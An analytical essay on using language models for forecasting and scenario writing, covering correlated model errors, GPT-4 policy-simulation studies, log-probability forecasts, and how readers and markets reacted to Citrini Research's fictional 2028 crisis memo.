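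Human review is another safeguard, although users can skip it. When The Economist asked the think tank RAND for a forecast, RAND's new AI system put the chance of regime collapse or replacement in Iran by the end of 2026 at 20%. Nobody had vetted the inputs or the output, although such vetting is customary for forecasts that government agencies commission. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), also published by RAND, recommends forecasting as a complement to intelligence analysts' existing methods, not a replacement. In Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026), Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, accepts prediction up to the point of decision but wants a human to be responsible for what follows.

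### Many users, few models

If importers make independent mistakes about a strike, some will have spare parts when it comes. If they all consult the same model, they may all be unprepared. A standard formula gives the number of independent forecasters that a group of $N$ is worth when the correlation between their errors is $\rho$:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which makes the three together worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the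 same direction, but Spiro cites a typical range of only 0.1 to 0.3 for people.

It is less clear whether people are copying these errors. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the answers language models later gave, but they were also generally moving towards the true outcomes, which could explain the shift. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users are more skilled forecasters than most people who consult a chatbot.

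The best remedy for a single user is to combine models that disagree. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues at the forecasting company Mantic searched for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 questions. The winning combination included four different models. Grok 4 ranked only third on its own but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were nearly interchangeable. They chose the combination using the same questions they scored it on, so its score is probably too high. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger one that duplicates the rest.

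Mixing models doesn't help if every importer uses the same mixture. If they all get a forecast of a 15% risk and try to book the same backup route, demand could raise its price from €20,000 to €40,000. Booking would then be worthwhile only if the risk were at least 20%, so the forecast would no longer justify it.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

In that example the forecast changes the cost of protection, but a forecast can also change the probability of the event itself. Suppose that the port's employers offer more money the more likely a strike looks. The chance of a strike is 60% if nobody publishes a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast lower it by 5. Publishing 60% would then reduce the real chance to 30%, so the forecast would defeat itself. The only published figure $q$ that stays accurate satisfies

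$$q = 0.6 - 0.5q$$

which gives 40%. A forecaster who wanted a good record would publish 40%, while one who wanted to prevent the strike could publish 100% and bring the real chance down to 10%. Harford has this second motive in mind when he warns that predictions are often attempts to shape the future.

The Akobo pilot shows how hard it is to score a forecast that prompts people to act. The model predicted displacement, the council intervened, and the displacement didn't happen. A simple tally would count this as a false alarm, but the council credits its own work. The claimed saving of €6.60 per euro depends on whether the forecast was right about what would have happened without the intervention. The council could test this by comparing places just above the trigger level with places just below it, where nobody acted.

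Other forecasts may help bring about what they predict. Scognamillo fears that a prediction of unrest will tempt some governments to crack down in advance, which could provoke the unrest. Forecasts can also draw unwelcome attention to vulnerable people, and IOM published its Somalia forecast with less geographic detail. Keeping a forecast secret avoids some of these effects but prevents the public from checking it.

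### The work of making a forecast

Harford's last objection would apply even if AI forecasts were accurate and harmless. He compares asking AI for a forecast to asking it for an essay, because the user gets the result without doing the thinking. A good scenario-planning exercise brings experts and decision makers together to think about the future in a structured way. Research by Philip Tetlock and others suggests that taking part in forecasting tournaments makes people less politically polarised.

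For most questions, though, nobody would have held a workshop, so the alternative to an $8 AI forecast is usually no forecast. Astral Codex Ten puts the cost of a team of human superforecasters at tens of thousands of dollars and several weeks, and few people would spend that to assess a charity's plan to end the common cold.

Harford's point is stronger for large decisions that involve many people. According to fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking*, researchers found that US policymakers had essentially ignored the results of the intelligence agencies' own forecasting tournament, even though the best teams were far more accurate than the control group. Officials may be more willing to act on a forecast if they help to choose the question and argue over the assumptions than if they receive only a number.

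## Model-written scenarios used to test a policy before it is passed

In the scenario-planning workshops that Harford values, participants describe several futures and ask how a plan would work in each. Unlike forecasters, they don't decide which future is most likely. The importer's managers might write stories about a long strike, a quick settlement that raises port fees, and shipping lines moving to another port. A larger stock of parts helps mainly in the first, while a contract with a second port helps in all three. The managers might never have thought of that contract if they had discussed only the 60% chance of a strike.

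Military planners, policy analysts and business strategists have used scenarios since the 1950s, according to *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025). The paper reviews 59 computing papers and finds that the method recently became popular in that field too, with the number of papers rising from about two a year in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024. The literature it reviews warns that scenarios are never neutral, because somebody chooses which futures to describe.

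Governments recommend the method to their officials. The UK Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* includes scenarios and "policy stress-testing", or checking a policy against several possible futures. A case study of the *Futures Toolkit* argues that forecasts based on past trends are insufficient for decisions that last decades, because they assume the world will stay broadly the same. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet advises officials to develop scenarios in groups. It cautions that good scenarios take a lot of time and that people can mistake them for forecasts.

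A language model can write a scenario in seconds, which makes it practical to write hundreds, including pairs that describe the same future with and without a new law.

### The same story with and without a law

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024), in *Simulating Policy Impacts*, used GPT-4 to test a rule on AI transparency. They started from 50 harms that generative AI might do to the news, a list that Kieslich and colleagues had compiled from the 119 stories in their study. The list was necessary because GPT-4 kept returning to a few familiar harms when given only a broad theme. Nine of its ten stories about well-being concerned mental harm, and none concerned physical harm. This narrowness is a serious weakness in a method meant to widen the range of futures people consider.

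For each harm, GPT-4 wrote three stories of about 300 words, set in the United States in 2029. Its instructions were to depict the harm without resolving it. A second prompt contained the full text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the only rule the study tested, and instructions to rewrite the story as if that law were in force. Among other things, the article requires AI companies to make their systems' output detectable as artificial, and publishers to disclose some AI-generated texts on matters of public interest.

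Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm. They dropped 11 harms, including discrimination and freedom of expression, because GPT-4 kept writing about something else. This left 117 pairs of stories about 39 harms.

The raters were 234 US residents recruited online. Each read three random pairs of stories, and half of each pair's raters saw the rewritten version first. They rated every story from 1 to 5 on how severe the harm was, how plausible the story was, how many people the harm could affect, and how specific the risk was to vulnerable people.

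### Results by type of harm

On average, the law lowered severity from 3.66 to 3.27 and the number of people affected from 3.79 to 3.56. Plausibility hardly changed (3.94 and 3.90), so readers found the world with the law about as believable as the world without it. The change in severity varied by theme:

| Theme | Harms | Severity without the law | With the law | Change | Statistically significant |
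|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | 1 | 3.78 | 2.89 | −0.89 | yes |
| Autonomy | 2 | 3.78 | 3.06 | −0.72 | yes |
| Labour | 5 | 3.83 | 3.20 | −0.63 | yes |
| Politics | 4 | 4.08 | 3.53 | −0.56 | yes |
| Well-being | 2 | 3.94 | 3.50 | −0.44 | yes |
| Trustworthiness | 5 | 3.44 | 3.09 | −0.36 | yes |
| Media quality | 12 | 3.59 | 3.25 | −0.34 | yes |
| Security | 2 | 3.67 | 3.56 | −0.11 | no |
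| Social cohesion | 4 | 3.33 | 3.28 | −0.06 | no |
| Education | 2 | 3.42 | 3.37 | −0.05 | no |

Barnett and colleagues conclude that people see the law as effective against harms to labour and well-being but largely ineffective for security and social cohesion. There are too few ratings to support some of these contrasts. Six people rated each pair, which should give 18 ratings per harm, but the published averages and significance levels fit only nine or ten. At that rate, the security result is based on about 18 ratings. If those ratings varied as much as the others, the margin of error is about plus or minus half a point, so the law could have helped as much with security as with well-being.

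The severity of one harm, media fatigue, rose by 0.22 points. The researchers suggest that labels give tired readers one more thing to process, but a change this small could easily be due to chance.

### What a lower rating means

A lower severity rating shows that the people who rated the stories found the second one less grim. But GPT-4 wrote the law's effects into that story, and nobody checked them against evidence about labels. In one pair, a reader called Mary feels trapped in partisan news. In the rewritten version, "AI-generated" labels prompt her to question what she reads and look for human-written articles with opposing arguments. Average severity fell from 4.67 to 2.67. It is reasonable to rate the harm lower if Mary reacts this way, but the rating is not evidence that real readers would.

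GPT-4's stories could also misstate the law. In another pair, a journalism graduate called Emily trusts articles with an "AI-generated" label because she knows that people have reviewed them. But Article 50 exempts a text from disclosure if a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility, so the label would tend to mark articles without such review. The researchers checked whether the stories depicted the right harm, not whether they applied the law correctly.

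The study also lacks a control. Some of the fall in severity might come from the rewriting itself, or from mentioning any new law. The researchers could have tested this by asking GPT-4 to rewrite the same stories with an irrelevant law in force, such as one on parking, and comparing the ratings.

People who had written their own scenarios were more divided about labels. Kieslich and colleagues asked them whether a duty to disclose AI use would change their stories. Of about 110 who answered, 43 expected it to be highly effective and 23 expected no effect. The doubters thought that readers would overlook the labels or stop caring about them, and that malicious actors would ignore the duty. Some compared labels to the warnings on cigarette packs. Planners could turn these objections into further versions of each story, such as one in which publishers break the law and one in which nobody reads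 the label. Barnett and colleagues asked for only one rewritten version of each story, so their method did little to explore how the law might fail.

### Stories that don't show their purpose

Both prompts prohibit analysis, solutions, takeaways and characters' reflections on what the events mean, because the researchers wanted to avoid influencing the raters. As a result, nothing in a finished story shows that it is half of a test, or that its prompt required something to go wrong. Time-R1's prompt similarly asked for news written as if on a future date, though a story about Emily's thoughts is harder to mistake for a news report.

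Someone who read all 117 original stories outside the study would find harm in every one and might conclude that harm is nearly certain. An origin label would not correct this impression, because the reader would also need to know that the prompt specified the harm, that each story has a matching version, and that nobody has estimated the probability of either. The plausibility ratings can't replace such an estimate, because raters judged only whether it was reasonable to conclude that something *may* happen, and vivid detail can make an unlikely story seem more probable.

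### The researchers' defence

Barnett and colleagues describe their results as perceptions and their method as a first step that takes few resources, to be followed by experiments or pilot programmes for the most promising policies. They acknowledge that they tested only part of one law, that they placed a European rule in an American setting, and that GPT-4's biases may affect both the stories and the law's simulated effects. They also want legal and policy experts to check whether those effects are plausible.

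The defence is reasonable for brainstorming, where a bad idea matters little. It is weaker for the other proposed use, ranking harms to decide where to spend scarce research money, because a policy that GPT-4 happened to portray badly might then never get a proper test.

### From one law to billions of combinations

In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) showed stories written by GPT-4 to 40 members of the public, who suggested what should be done and by whom. The researchers used GPT-4 because human writers tend to mix several harms in one plot, which makes it harder to ask about just one. Another 86 people then rated 228 suggestions. Fact-checking ranked high, while bans and strict limits on AI ranked low.

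Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, searched for the best combinations of these measures against political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. The 31 measures against manipulation alone allow more than 2 billion combinations. A newer OpenAI model, o3-mini, rewrote three stories for each combination tested, and the same model then rated the results. Each combination received the score

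$$F = \alpha M - \beta C + \gamma D$$

where $M$ is the fall in harm (65% severity and 35% number of people affected), $C$ is the cost and $D$ is public support. The four researchers estimated the costs themselves. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ express how much a policymaker cares about each part.

A genetic algorithm did the searching. It starts with random combinations, mixes those that score well, occasionally adds or drops a measure at random, and repeats this until the scores stop improving. The researchers varied the weights and averaged the results over the three harms:

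| What counted | Measures chosen | Fall in severity |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only | 11 | 1.76 |
| Harm and public support equally | 7 | 1.73 |
| All three, mostly harm | 5 | 1.58 |
| Harm and cost equally | 3 | 1.67 |
| All three, mostly cost | 2 | 1.42 |
| All three, mostly public support | 2 | 1.19 |
| All three equally | 1 | 1.28 |

Eleven measures reduced severity by only 0.09 points more than three did. The extra measures may achieve little, or a story of about 300 words may be too short to show their effects.

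When the score ignored cost, two thirds of the runs chose at least one measure that the researchers considered illegal or technically impossible. The researchers included mandatory labelling of AI-generated social media posts among these measures, because nobody can reliably identify such posts. A requirement that news publishers disclose their use of AI was cheap and popular, and it appeared in half of the final combinations of measures against manipulation.

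The falls in severity are probably overstated. Each score depends partly on how the model happened to word three rewritten stories, so a search that keeps the highest scores also favours lucky wording. Repeated runs with the same weights often ended with different combinations that scored about equally well, so a policymaker shouldn't read much into any single winning combination.

One published example shows how a scenario's wording could matter. In the original story, Jenna has lost her job as a journalist to AI, and the memory of her redundancy notice still stings. The rewritten version adds two measures that limit AI in news stories and strengthen the human element in journalism. The mood is happier and Jenna enjoys reading a warmer newspaper, but she is still unemployed.

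### How well the model's ratings match people's

To check the model's ratings, the researchers asked 109 people to rate 18 stories. The correlation between the model's ratings and people's average ratings was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number affected and 0.62 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. With only 18 stories, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9 for severity and from about 0.2 to 0.8 for plausibility.

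People also disagree with one another. In the 2024 ratings, agreement between individual raters was only 0.07 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Averaging helps, and a standard formula gives the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings when single ratings have reliability $r$:

$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

If a single rating has a reliability of 0.07, the average of six ratings has a reliability of only 0.31. The new survey collected about 36 ratings per story, which would raise the reliability of the average to 0.73. Given those reliabilities, the model matched people's average view of severity about as well as anyone could expect.

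However, the search depends on the fall in rating between two versions of a story, while the reported correlations concern ratings of separate stories. A model could rank stories correctly and still exaggerate the effect of a law. Barnett and colleagues argue that any bias o3-mini has towards its own writing would inflate all the falls and leave the ranking of policies unchanged. They also found that two Claude models gave lower ratings but similar falls. This is reassuring about o3-mini's possible bias, but less so about assumptions in the instructions. The rating prompt includes the line "subtle or ignored disclosures are weak mitigations", which partly determines in advance how much a label can help.

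The researchers emphasise that they measure perceived rather than actual harm reduction, and that the method should support policymakers without replacing them. No policymaker has tested it yet. A run for one harm and one set of weights took a couple of days and cost $60 to $180, far less than a trial. The method may be most defensible as a way to start a discussion, since changing the weights forces people to state how much they care about cost and public opinion.

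### Invented events with a date and a probability

The stories about 2029 have no rules for deciding whether they came true, so nobody will be able to score them even in 2029. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025) describes a system that also invents future events but gives each one a time frame and a probability. In February 2024 the system produced 150 events on 15 topics, based on trends in about 45,000 recent articles. The company behind it checked them in October 2024.

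The probability comes from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Most systems use only the number the model finally writes. Soru and Marshall's system takes all the candidate numbers $P_i$ and averages them, giving more weight to those the model was more likely to write:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_i e^{w_i} P_i}{\sum_i e^{w_i}}$$

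Here $w_i$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write $P_i$, so $e^{w_i}$ is that probability itself. Suppose that, when asked about the dockworkers' strike, the model has a 50% chance of writing "60%", a 30% chance of writing "70%" and a 20% chance of writing "40%". The forecast is then

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.59$$

The system also reports the spread of the model's candidate answers, in this case about 10 percentage points. But a model can give consistent answers and still be wrong, so Soru and Marshall used the outcomes of half the events to learn a correction, then tested the corrected probabilities on the other 72.

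The system had a Brier score of 0.186 on those events, compared with 0.236 for GPT-4o on its own and 0.250 for answering 50% every time. But it may not beat a constant forecast of the base rate, the share of events that happened. If that share is $b$, the constant forecast scores $b(1-b)$, which is 0.186 or better when $b$ is below about 25% or above about 75%. Soru and Marshall don't report the share. The correction could have learned it from the first half of the events, while GPT-4o on its own didn't have that advantage.

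OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, so the system must have calculated the probabilities more than two months after it wrote the events. It searches for news before making an estimate, and Soru and Marshall don't mention excluding articles published after February. Any later articles it found would have made the task easier.

Even so, readers can check whether this system's output is wrong, which they can't do with the stories about Mary and Jenna. Its errors show where it needs work. For example, it underestimated the probability of events related to climate change and overestimated the probability of events related to energy.

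A policymaker could test a labelling law in a similar way, replacing Mary's story with a measurable outcome, such as the share of adults who can tell which of ten news articles AI wrote. The model would forecast that outcome for 2029 twice, once assuming the law passes and once assuming it doesn't. People could later check the forecast for whichever case occurred, although, as with the mediator in the dockworkers' strike, the difference between the two forecasts wouldn't prove what the law does.

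Soru and Marshall suggest combining several forecasts into longer scenarios. The system would then have to estimate the chance of each event given the earlier ones, which the 2024 test did not cover. For example, if a strike has a 60% chance and a plant closure has a 20% chance, the chance of both is 12% if the two are unrelated, but 20% if the plant would close only because of a strike.

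## A memo dated June 2028 and the market fall that followed

The stories about Mary and Emily had only a few hundred readers, who were recruited to rate them. On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a much longer story about AI for free on the newsletter platform Substack, and it went viral. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In it, American unemployment has reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, has fallen 38% from its peak in October 2026. When share prices fell on the Monday after publication, many commentators blamed the memo.

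The memo credits its text to Citrini Research, which the analyst James van Geelen founded, and its idea to a co-author, Alap Shah. It also thanks a proofreader. gu-log's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a blog post, says the work took 100 hours but gives no source. The memo's authors don't appear to have said whether they used AI to write it. The case is still relevant to AI forecasts because a language model can write a memo from the future on request, as Time-R1 did with news items. It also shows how readers treated a clear label when they had money at stake.

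### The scenario and its label

In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI and spend the savings on more AI. The people who lost their jobs spend less, so companies that sell to consumers cut staff too. AI assistants constantly compare prices for their users, which ruins businesses that profit from customers' habits, such as the delivery service DoorDash. The assistants also find ways around credit card fees. In 2027 software companies start to default on loans from private lenders. By June 2028 investors doubt even the mortgages of people with excellent credit records.

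The authors label the text a "thought exercise" in the subtitle and "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface. At the end, they return to February 2026 and write that they are certain some of these events won't happen.

Between those notices, the text looks like financial news, with headlines in capital letters credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times* and dated 2026 and 2027. In one from September 2027, the software company Zendesk has broken the terms of a $5 billion loan. The authors made up only the default, and they describe the loan as part of a real buyout in 2022. Someone who saw that passage in a screenshot would have trouble telling the real loan from the invented default.

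The memo also gives no probability for its scenario. Van Geelen put it at 10% to 15% in an interview on Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast, *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026), dated 28 February, six days after the memo came out.

### What fell on 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1.0% on the Monday, and the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell 1.7%, or 821 points. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, reported the day for the Associated Press without mentioning the memo. Choe wrote that stocks fell mainly because President Trump had announced on Saturday that a new import tariff would be 15% instead of 10%, and because investors were still selling shares in companies that might lose business to AI. Cybersecurity shares had been falling because of a new Anthropic tool that finds security flaws in software. Airline shares fell because a snowstorm had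 grounded thousands of flights.

In Bloomberg's *Taleb, Citrini fuel AI scare trade*, Vlastelica and Ford reported that shares in DoorDash, American Express and two large private investment firms, KKR and Blackstone, all named in the memo, each fell at least 6%. They also reported that Anthropic published a post about using its coding tool to modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that runs mainly on IBM computers, and that IBM had its worst day since 2000. Nassim Taleb, who wrote *The Black Swan*, warned of bankruptcies among software companies.

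The table adds figures from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* and from a discussion on the forum LessWrong, also titled *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

| Company | Named in the memo | Change on 23 February |
|---|---|---|
| KKR | yes | −8.9% |
| Capital One | yes | −8.8% |
| American Express | yes | −7.2% |
| DoorDash | yes | −6.6% |
| Mastercard | yes | −5.8% |
| Blue Owl | yes | −3.4% |
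| IBM | no | −13% |
| CrowdStrike | no | −9.8% |
| AppLovin | no | −9.1% |
| Ares Management | no | −7.0% |

The companies named in the memo did much worse than the index, but so did several that it doesn't name. KKR, Blue Owl and Ares all invest in private loans. The memo names the first two, which lost 6.2% on average, while Ares lost 7.0%. Three companies are too few to settle the question, and journalists tend to list the shares that moved most, but these figures give little reason to think that being named made a company's shares fall further. Some reporters didn't distinguish between companies the memo names and those it doesn't. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, wrote that many stocks named in the memo had tanked, then listed four companies that don't appear in it, including CrowdStrike and IBM.

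### How much of the fall was the memo's doing

Opinions varied widely on the memo's role in the fall. TheStreet Pro's *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* called it the "primary reason" for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the fall might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction". The economist Paul Krugman said only that the memo "may have played a role".

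Nobody appears to have measured the memo's share. The usual tool is an event study, which compares a company's return on the day, $R_i$, with the return that its past relationship to the whole market, $R_m$, would lead one to expect:

$$AR_i = R_i - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_m)$$

The remainder $AR_i$ is the abnormal return. If DoorDash shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the index (a made-up figure) and $\alpha_i$ is close to zero, we would expect them to fall about 1.5% when the index falls 1.0%. About 5 of the 6.6 points DoorDash lost would then be abnormal. But those 5 points include every influence on DoorDash that day, such as the wider fear of AI, and the method can't separate those influences. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), an event study of news about AI agents, doesn't report a separate result for 23 February because there was another event the next day, and the study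 would have counted the same news twice.

Sosnick (2026), in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*, noted that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat and briefly rose before it fell. Investors had been able to read about both the memo and the higher tariff before trading began, so the delay also doesn't favour one cause over the other.

The fall was also smaller than the attention suggests. Fortune (2026) reported that the index had dropped 1.6% on similar fears about AI on 12 February, ten days before the memo. On the Tuesday after the memo, it rose 0.8%, recovering most of Monday's loss. The memo probably contributed to the losses of delivery, payment and lending companies, since the selling matched its story closely. Its effect on the whole market could have been anywhere from almost nothing to most of 1%.

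### From a scenario to a forecast

Within a day, headlines were presenting the scenario as a forecast. Invezz headlined *Citrini research* (2026) with the claim that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". Fortune described the firm as warning of "the 2028 AI crisis nobody sees coming". A few days later, IBTimes UK published *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*.

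Even people who knew the difference between a scenario and a prediction called the memo a prediction. Lichtenberg (2026), in *People are getting fake news on their phones*, pointed out that the authors had explicitly offered a scenario, and warned that it "risked mutating into fact" as it spread. Two days later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, wrote that Citrini "predicts a bloodbath in private credit". Krugman introduced the memo as a scenario but then wrote twice about what it "predicts". On LessWrong, where users routinely discuss probabilities, one reader enjoyed "these financial predictions".

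People may describe a scenario as a prediction partly because English has no common verb for describing an event in a scenario without predicting it. The memo makes this mistake easier because it uses the past tense and exact figures, as a very confident forecaster might, and its disclaimer is easy to leave out of a headline.

Many people did see the label, though. Vlastelica and Ford quoted it, as did other reporters. Michael O'Rourke, a market strategist, complained to them that the market had withstood real bad news and now "a literal work of fiction sends it into a tailspin". If the memo did cause much of the selling, the people who sold because of it could easily have known that it was fiction.

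### The Martians of 1938

In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, Krugman compared the memo to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which presented a Martian invasion as live news on 30 October 1938. Announcers occasionally told listeners it was a play, but Krugman says thousands panicked anyway. He thinks the Depression and the approach of war had prepared Americans for bad news, much as tariffs and the threat of a war with Iran had unsettled investors in 2026.

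Historians doubt that the broadcast caused a panic. Pooley and Socolow (2013), in *The Myth of the War of the Worlds Panic*, cite a telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening, in which only 2% reported listening to the play. They argue that newspapers, which were losing advertising to radio, exaggerated a few scattered reports. If they are right, the two cases are also alike in that an appealing story about fiction causing a panic went beyond the evidence.

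One older finding about the broadcast seems more secure. The psychologist Hadley Cantril interviewed listeners for *The Invasion from Mars* (1940) and found that people who tuned in late were much more likely to take the play for news, because they had missed the opening announcement. People who first saw the memo as a screenshot or a headline had also missed its opening.

### The economic rebuttals

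Within days, Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a reply by its strategist Frank Flight, which Lichtenberg's second article summarises. New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, and Flight saw no sign of a sudden jump in the use of AI at work. He also argued that replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies use now. If that demand made computing more expensive than labour for some tasks, companies would keep their workers.

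His main objection concerns spending. When AI makes goods cheaper, customers can buy more with the same money, and the owners of AI companies spend or invest their profits. For demand to collapse as in the memo, wages would have to collapse and the owners would have to spend almost nothing. Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* made a similar point with the basic equation of national accounts:

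$$Y = C + I + G + NX$$

Output is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and net exports. If AI raises output while people consume less, one of the other terms must rise, and Armstrong doubted that companies would keep investing with nobody to buy the products. This objection is strongest against the memo's early stage, when output booms but the gains don't reach consumers. By mid-2027 the memo's economy is in an ordinary recession with falling output, so the objection applies less.

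Krugman agreed that disrupting some industries wouldn't reduce total demand, with one exception. If the people and companies that lose from AI have large debts, they might cut their spending by more than the winners increase theirs. He sees no evidence of this. The second half of the memo is about such debts, so the disagreement is about how much the potential losers owe and how quickly they would lose their income. A bank could use its own loan book to check how much they owe, which is a sensible use of a scenario even if its ending is unlikely.

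In a milder version of the story, workers could do badly for decades without a crash. Armstrong's correspondents pointed to the "Engels' pause" in early industrial Britain, when output per person rose but wages stagnated.

Part of the rebuttal got the memo's dates wrong. Flight cited figures showing that job postings for software engineers had risen 11% in a year. Lichtenberg set this against the memo's claim that software jobs are "currently collapsing", but the memo places the collapse in postings in November and December 2026. Data from early 2026 can show that the collapse hadn't begun, but can't rule it out for later that year.

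### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Every added event makes the memo's full story less likely, as with the steps that led to the idle car plant. But psychologists have shown that people can judge a story more likely when events are added to it.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda to 142 students. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. The students had to say whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more likely, yet 85% chose it. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

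They found the same pattern in forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and the other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The typical estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of extreme answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second estimate was more than three times as high because the invasion supplied a reason for the break, and the memo likewise gives readers a reason for every step.

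The size of the effect depends on how the question is worded. In another of their experiments, students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. When the question asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25% did. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated a later version of the Linda experiment with 1,032 people and found the effect again, but not for a second character, James, so it doesn't occur with every story.

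Just imagining an event can also make people judge it more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked people before the 1976 presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory then rated it as more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. A second experiment, about a college football team's season, had a similar result. Carroll's explanation was that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily it comes to mind, and imagining the event had made that easier. The participants knew that what they imagined was hypothetical, so knowing that a story is hypothetical may not protect a reader from this effect.

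Imagining can affect behaviour too. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) visited residents of an American city that was about to get cable television. Later, 47% of those asked to imagine themselves enjoying it subscribed, compared with 20% of those who only heard about its advantages.

The effect can reverse when an event is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) asked students to imagine catching a disease. Familiar symptoms such as headaches made the disease seem more likely, while vague ones such as an inflamed liver made it seem less likely. Most office workers can easily picture what happens to one of the memo's characters, who loses a $180,000 job at a software company and ends up driving for Uber on $45,000.

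None of these experiments involved the memo, and nobody seems to have asked investors how likely they thought a crash was before and after reading it. Still, the experiments make it plausible that readers who accepted that the memo was "a scenario, not a prediction" came away overestimating the chance of a crash. Separate controlled tests of labels come closer to the question.

Writing several scenarios, as planners are usually advised to do, does not always solve the problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through various detailed futures for a country. They then gave mutually exclusive futures probabilities that added up to more than 100%, because each future became more believable as they worked through it.

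### Investors may have reacted sensibly

A reader who finds a crash more likely after reading the memo hasn't necessarily made a mistake. The total chance of a crash is

$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{crash with mass AI layoffs}) + P(\text{crash without them})$$

An investor who had never considered the first term should raise the total after learning about it. The fallacy would be to rate the first term higher than the total. Some of the analysts in Istanbul may likewise not have thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman found a smaller effect for a fall in oil consumption after a price rise, and suggested that people think of the price rise without prompting.

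How much more likely would the scenario have to seem to justify the fall? In the memo, the S&P 500 peaks near 8,000 and then loses 38%, which leaves it at about 4,960. That is 28% below its close on the Friday before publication. If the index was otherwise worth its Friday price, and we ignore interest and investors' dislike of risk, the whole of Monday's fall would require a rise in probability of

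$$\frac{1.04\%}{28\%} \approx 0.037$$

or less than four percentage points. An investor who had given the scenario no chance at all and then accepted van Geelen's 10% to 15% should have marked the index down by 3% to 4%. By that standard the market barely moved.

Several people read the memo this way. Li, in *How to Read "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" as a Leader*, recommended it to managers as a stress test and thought it compressed 10 to 20 years of change into a few. The hosts of the investment podcast Excess Returns (*Full Transcript*, 2026) treated it as one of many possible outcomes, each with its own probability. A co-founder of DoorDash responded that the industry would need to adapt to AI shopping agents.

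Few investors can have overlooked the risk, which is a difficulty for this reading. Software companies had already lost about $2 trillion in value because of fears about AI, according to Lichtenberg's first article. Krugman emphasised that the memo contained no new facts. An argument can still change a price if it connects known facts in a new way, and the step from lost office jobs to mortgages may have been new to many investors. Traders could also have sold without believing any of the memo, because they expected others to sell. The quick recovery looks more like nerves than a lasting change of opinion, although other news also affected prices on the Tuesday.

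Later prices don't show whether the memo was right. The S&P 500 stood at about 7,409 in early December 2026, according to market figures published with *Wall Street's AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (Duprey, 2026). That is 8% above its close on 23 February, but shares also rise for most of 2026 in the memo's scenario. The memo's figures for June 2028 are at least precise enough to check, unlike GPT-4's stories about 2029.

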